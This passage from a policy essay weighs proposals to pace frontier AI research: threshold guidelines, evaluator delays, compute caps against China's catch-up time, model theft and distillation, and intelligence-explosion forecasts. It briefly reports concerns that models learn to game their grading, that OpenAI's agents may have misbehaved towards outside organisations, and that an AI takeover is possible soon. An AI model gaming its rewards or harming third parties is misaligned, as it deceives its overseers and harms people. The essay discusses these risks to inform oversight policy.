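If a company crossed a threshold, the government would consider how to move researchers and computing power away from the dangerous activity. Some would go to serving customers and building new applications. The rest would go to making further automation safer, either through research on the models or by preparing society for them, for example by patching software before attackers exploit it. The guidelines would also cover how to do this without ruining the companies.

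Crossing a threshold would lead only to "consideration" of these steps. IFP does not think today's automation justifies them, and it does not ask anyone to commit to the guidelines in advance. It thinks the main benefit is getting government and industry to plan for sudden rapid progress before it happens. It also wants any measure to do little harm if the danger never arrives, without putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that somebody could misuse.

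A conditional plan can attract people who disagree about the future. Someone who expects automated research to stall also expects no company to cross the threshold, so they lose nothing by agreeing to the plan.

Officials may notice too late that AI research has sped up. METR needed eleven weeks to estimate how fast Anthropic's research was moving, and at ten times the normal pace, eleven weeks covers about two years of ordinary progress. IFP proposes to shorten this delay by giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and placing some CAISI staff inside the companies. The plan leaves officials to agree on a response once they have the measurement.

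### Who should set the pace

OpenAI has supported pacing in general terms. Its official account backed the July letter, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Fist and Khan, two researchers at IFP. Altman also responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, and Greg Brockman signed the Accord for the company. None of these statements specifies a limit that OpenAI would accept.

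OpenAI also aims to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. According to a social media post reproduced with Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that AI able to do AI research is the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of models that sell. Wanting automated research is consistent with wanting everyone to slow down once it arrives. But a company gives up nothing by supporting pacing until someone proposes a particular rule.

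Leicht's remark that pacing is easier to support than to define applies to the whole industry. More than 1,300 employees signed a letter and six companies signed an Accord, but neither document specifies a limit. The leading company loses most from a waiting period, while companies that rely on better models for future sales lose most from a compute cap. A company can therefore favour pacing in general but oppose each specific version of it.

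In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) says he thinks the companies should not be choosing at all. He accepts that Amodei probably means what he writes, but objects that all of Amodei's proposals also benefit Anthropic, which already does the testing it wants the law to require of others, and that Anthropic can revise the proposals when they get in its way. He argues that bank supervisors are effective because the law puts them in place and backs them with heavy fines.

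Karpf also predicts that evaluators who sit beside a company's staff and do similar work for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for jobs there. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If the evaluators don't have the skills to get such a job, he predicts, the company will outmatch them. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

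METR takes no payment from Anthropic, so the comparison with Arthur Andersen is loose. But the problem with salaries is real, and a government agency would have it too. CAISI's proposed budget would pay for 210 people at $400,000 each, with nothing left for other expenses.

Karpf's argument is stronger against voluntary evaluation than against Amodei's proposed law, which would require evaluators. He replies that the industry should not shape that law either, and the leaked bill gives him some support. He would rather see the Federal Trade Commission enforce existing rules more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm from their products. Liability works well when a company can pay for the damage afterwards, but companies could not pay for the worst outcomes that the July letter's signatories fear.

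### What slowing would cost the US lead

The most common objection to these laws is that Chinese companies would not have to obey them. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US is four to eight months ahead, and that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped completely. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies would make the same progress more slowly.

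*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, attributes the difference in speed to computing power. Parrack estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading US company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Extra hardware has diminishing returns in research, so he expects the US company to work about 1.9 times as fast when the two companies' models are equally good. At that ratio, a Chinese company would need about eleven months to cover a six-month lead, which fits the AI Futures Project's estimate.

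The figure of 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, so Parrack's estimate agrees with Gan's assumption about how computing power affects the pace of research. This makes it possible to estimate how a compute cap would affect the race. Suppose that both companies start by using 66% of their computing power for capabilities research, and that only the American one then accepts a cap:

| US company's research share | Research computing power compared with its rival | Research speed compared with its rival |
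|---:|---:|---:|
| 66% (no cap) | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 38% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 19% | Equal | Equal |
| 15% | 0.8 times | 0.9 times |
| 5% | 0.27 times | 0.5 times |

The US company could cut its research share to about 19% and keep its lead. Under the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean modelled, the Chinese company would take many years to catch up. Under a 5% cap, it would take about two years, compared with one year after a complete halt. The calculation assumes that the hardware ratio stays the same and that China can't copy American work, and neither is certain.

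Parrack suggests that the US could devote twice as much computing power to research as China does, which would still extend its lead, and use the rest for safety and security. He adds that the US could run about nine times as many AI workers as China even if their models were equally good, which would matter for the economy and for defence against cyberattacks. This advantage would shrink if China's models became much better, since many weaker agents may not match a few strong ones.

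He also doubts that going as fast as possible is the fastest way to make progress. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have misbehaved towards them. A steadier pace might slow progress very little if it prevented such setbacks. This is plausible, but OpenAI is one company, and nobody knows whether going more slowly would have prevented its incidents.

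Parrack considers that the argument could fail if China pooled its hardware and the US couldn't. Four Chinese companies of equal size would together have slightly more computing power than the leading US company. He also considers that it could fail if export controls, the US rules that limit China's access to advanced chips, didn't work. The case for slowing down safely therefore depends partly on a policy that isn't about pacing. IFP wants to tighten those controls and make sure the US can build enough power plants and data centres.

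One reader of Fist and Khan's article asked whether a plan to extend the American lead contradicts a plan to slow dangerous research. Export controls and better security don't conflict with slowing research, because they hold back China without speeding up anyone in the US. New data centres might, unless a rule governs what companies use them for.

### Copying and theft

Chinese companies may not have to make every advance themselves, because they can train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) cites an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

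Theft would be even faster. Parrack calls the US lead "functionally illusory" if another state can steal a model's weights or algorithmic secrets. He does not think US companies are on course to withstand attacks by a determined state, and he sees time to improve security as one of the main benefits of pacing.

Copying weakens the objection about China if Chinese companies depend heavily on American models, because they will slow down when American companies do. If they don't depend heavily on those models, US computing power is a more reliable advantage. The worst case for the US is a single theft of a powerful unreleased model, because the thief would develop it at full speed while its owner followed a rule to go slowly.

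During a waiting period, the new model already exists, so someone can steal it. A compute cap delays the model, but it also moves hardware to serving customers, and distillation works through customer accounts. Either rule would need better security alongside it.

### The case for pressing on

One can accept that AI is dangerous and still make a good case against slowing down now. The US can delay only as long as its lead over China lasts without falling behind, and by the AI Futures Project's own reasoning, a month of delay is worth more later. If the US used up its lead on today's models, it would have none left for the ones that matter most. On this view, US companies should stay as far ahead as possible and slow down only when those models are close.

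Delay also does harm even if nothing goes wrong. IFP lists new cures, other scientific breakthroughs and faster economic growth among the benefits of more advanced AI, and people who are ill now would be among those harmed by waiting. And slowing down would make the world less safe if it let a hostile or careless developer reach the most powerful AI first. Amodei opposes a pause partly for this reason.

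This argument works only if someone can recognise the right moment to slow down and act on it. Companies already disagree with their own evaluators about how fast research is moving. Waiting periods and caps also need auditors, records and practice, which a government couldn't put in place in the last few weeks. The argument is therefore a good reason not to use up the whole lead today, but it is a weak reason to delay setting up the controls. Slowing research also doesn't use up chips, so the US could give up some months of its lead and keep its larger advantage in hardware.

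### How fast the loop will run

Much of the urgency comes from the expectation that AI will improve itself faster and faster. Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, thinks it probably won't. He estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI progress would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone accelerate.

A simple example shows what this means. Suppose that every improvement in AI leads to a further improvement *r* times as large, which leads to another, and so on. If *r* is less than 1, the total is:

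total improvement = first improvement ÷ (1 − *r*)

If the loop is a fifth as strong as it needs to be to sustain itself, *r* is 0.2, and a 10% improvement eventually becomes 12.5%. If *r* is 0.1, it becomes about 11%. The improvement keeps growing without further help only if *r* reaches 1. Naam's evidence for a weak loop includes sharply diminishing returns and the exponentially growing resources companies need to maintain the current pace.

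Naam wrote in September, before METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. That estimate counts against his claim that there was no sign of acceleration, but it does not refute his main point, because a pace that doubles and then holds steady is not an explosion. He also says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) supports part of his view with mathematics. In some economic models, AI capability rises towards infinity by a fixed date. The paper shows that this is harder to achieve than those models suggest, because it happens only if the time taken by each pass through the loop shrinks quickly towards zero. Growth can be faster than exponential without capability rising towards infinity by a fixed date.

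A waiting period would rule out this extreme case, because no cycle could be shorter than the wait. Growth could still be very rapid.

The economics writer Noah Smith, whose blog published Naam's essay, is agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. He doubts that it matters much in practice, since AI already outperforms people in many respects and will probably soon outperform them in most. A slower loop would leave more time to prepare, but companies would still build systems that they might not be able to control. Naam's doubts are a stronger argument against an immediate pause than against IFP's thresholds, which would take effect only if he turned out to be wrong.

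### How long safety work needs

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, expects very rapid progress soon, considers an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. In public lectures in November, Christiano explained his worry that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

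Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research by the end of 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it that year. He also warns against plans that assume everything will happen in 2027 and have no fallback if it doesn't.

Christiano's forecast is at the early end, and the general case for a pause does not depend on it. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. The US lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the US is serious, then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown.

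Amodei says little about international agreements in his November essay. If he is right that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, the US could gain much of that time on its own, because a 15% cap might add a year while only slightly reducing its lead. If Lifland is right, most of the work would still be undone after that year, and US companies would then have to choose between continuing without adequate safeguards and letting China catch up.

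The disagreement about safety research therefore matters more to the choice of policy than the exact size of the American lead. Even a twelve-month lead would be too short for Lifland, while six months might be enough for Amodei. Neither can cite a measurement of how quickly alignment research is progressing.

### Whether rivals would follow

In a joint slowdown, each country would need to know what the other was doing. IFP thinks that the US could probably enforce a domestic rule today with ordinary legal threats, but that a reliable agreement between countries would need better technology for checking how data centres are used. It proposes a government and industry consortium to develop this technology, test sites for the hardware, and a data centre that outsiders could fully verify. Under its proposal, US intelligence agencies would also watch China's AI companies for signs of dangerous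 progress and learn to monitor China's computing power without its cooperation.

Amodei notes that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a small first step. He wants the two countries to coordinate on safety while the US keeps its export controls. These aims may conflict, because China has less reason to slow down for a country that is trying to keep it behind. But the US could also offer to ease the controls in return for an agreement.

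Nobody knows how China would respond to a serious offer, but a three-month halt in US research would be a limited way to find out. If China needs about a year to catch up, the halt would use up about a quarter of the US lead. During those months the US could propose an agreement and see whether China accepted inspections or slowed its largest training runs. Three months is very short for a negotiation between rivals, and China might use the time to narrow the gap. If it did, the US would still have most of its lead and a much better idea of China's intentions.

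If China's leaders seem determined to race whatever happens, Lifland's fallback is for the US to resume development as slowly as it can without losing, and to try to slow China down by other means. On the hardware figures above, a US company could match its Chinese rival's speed with about 19% of its computing power and use much of the rest for safety.
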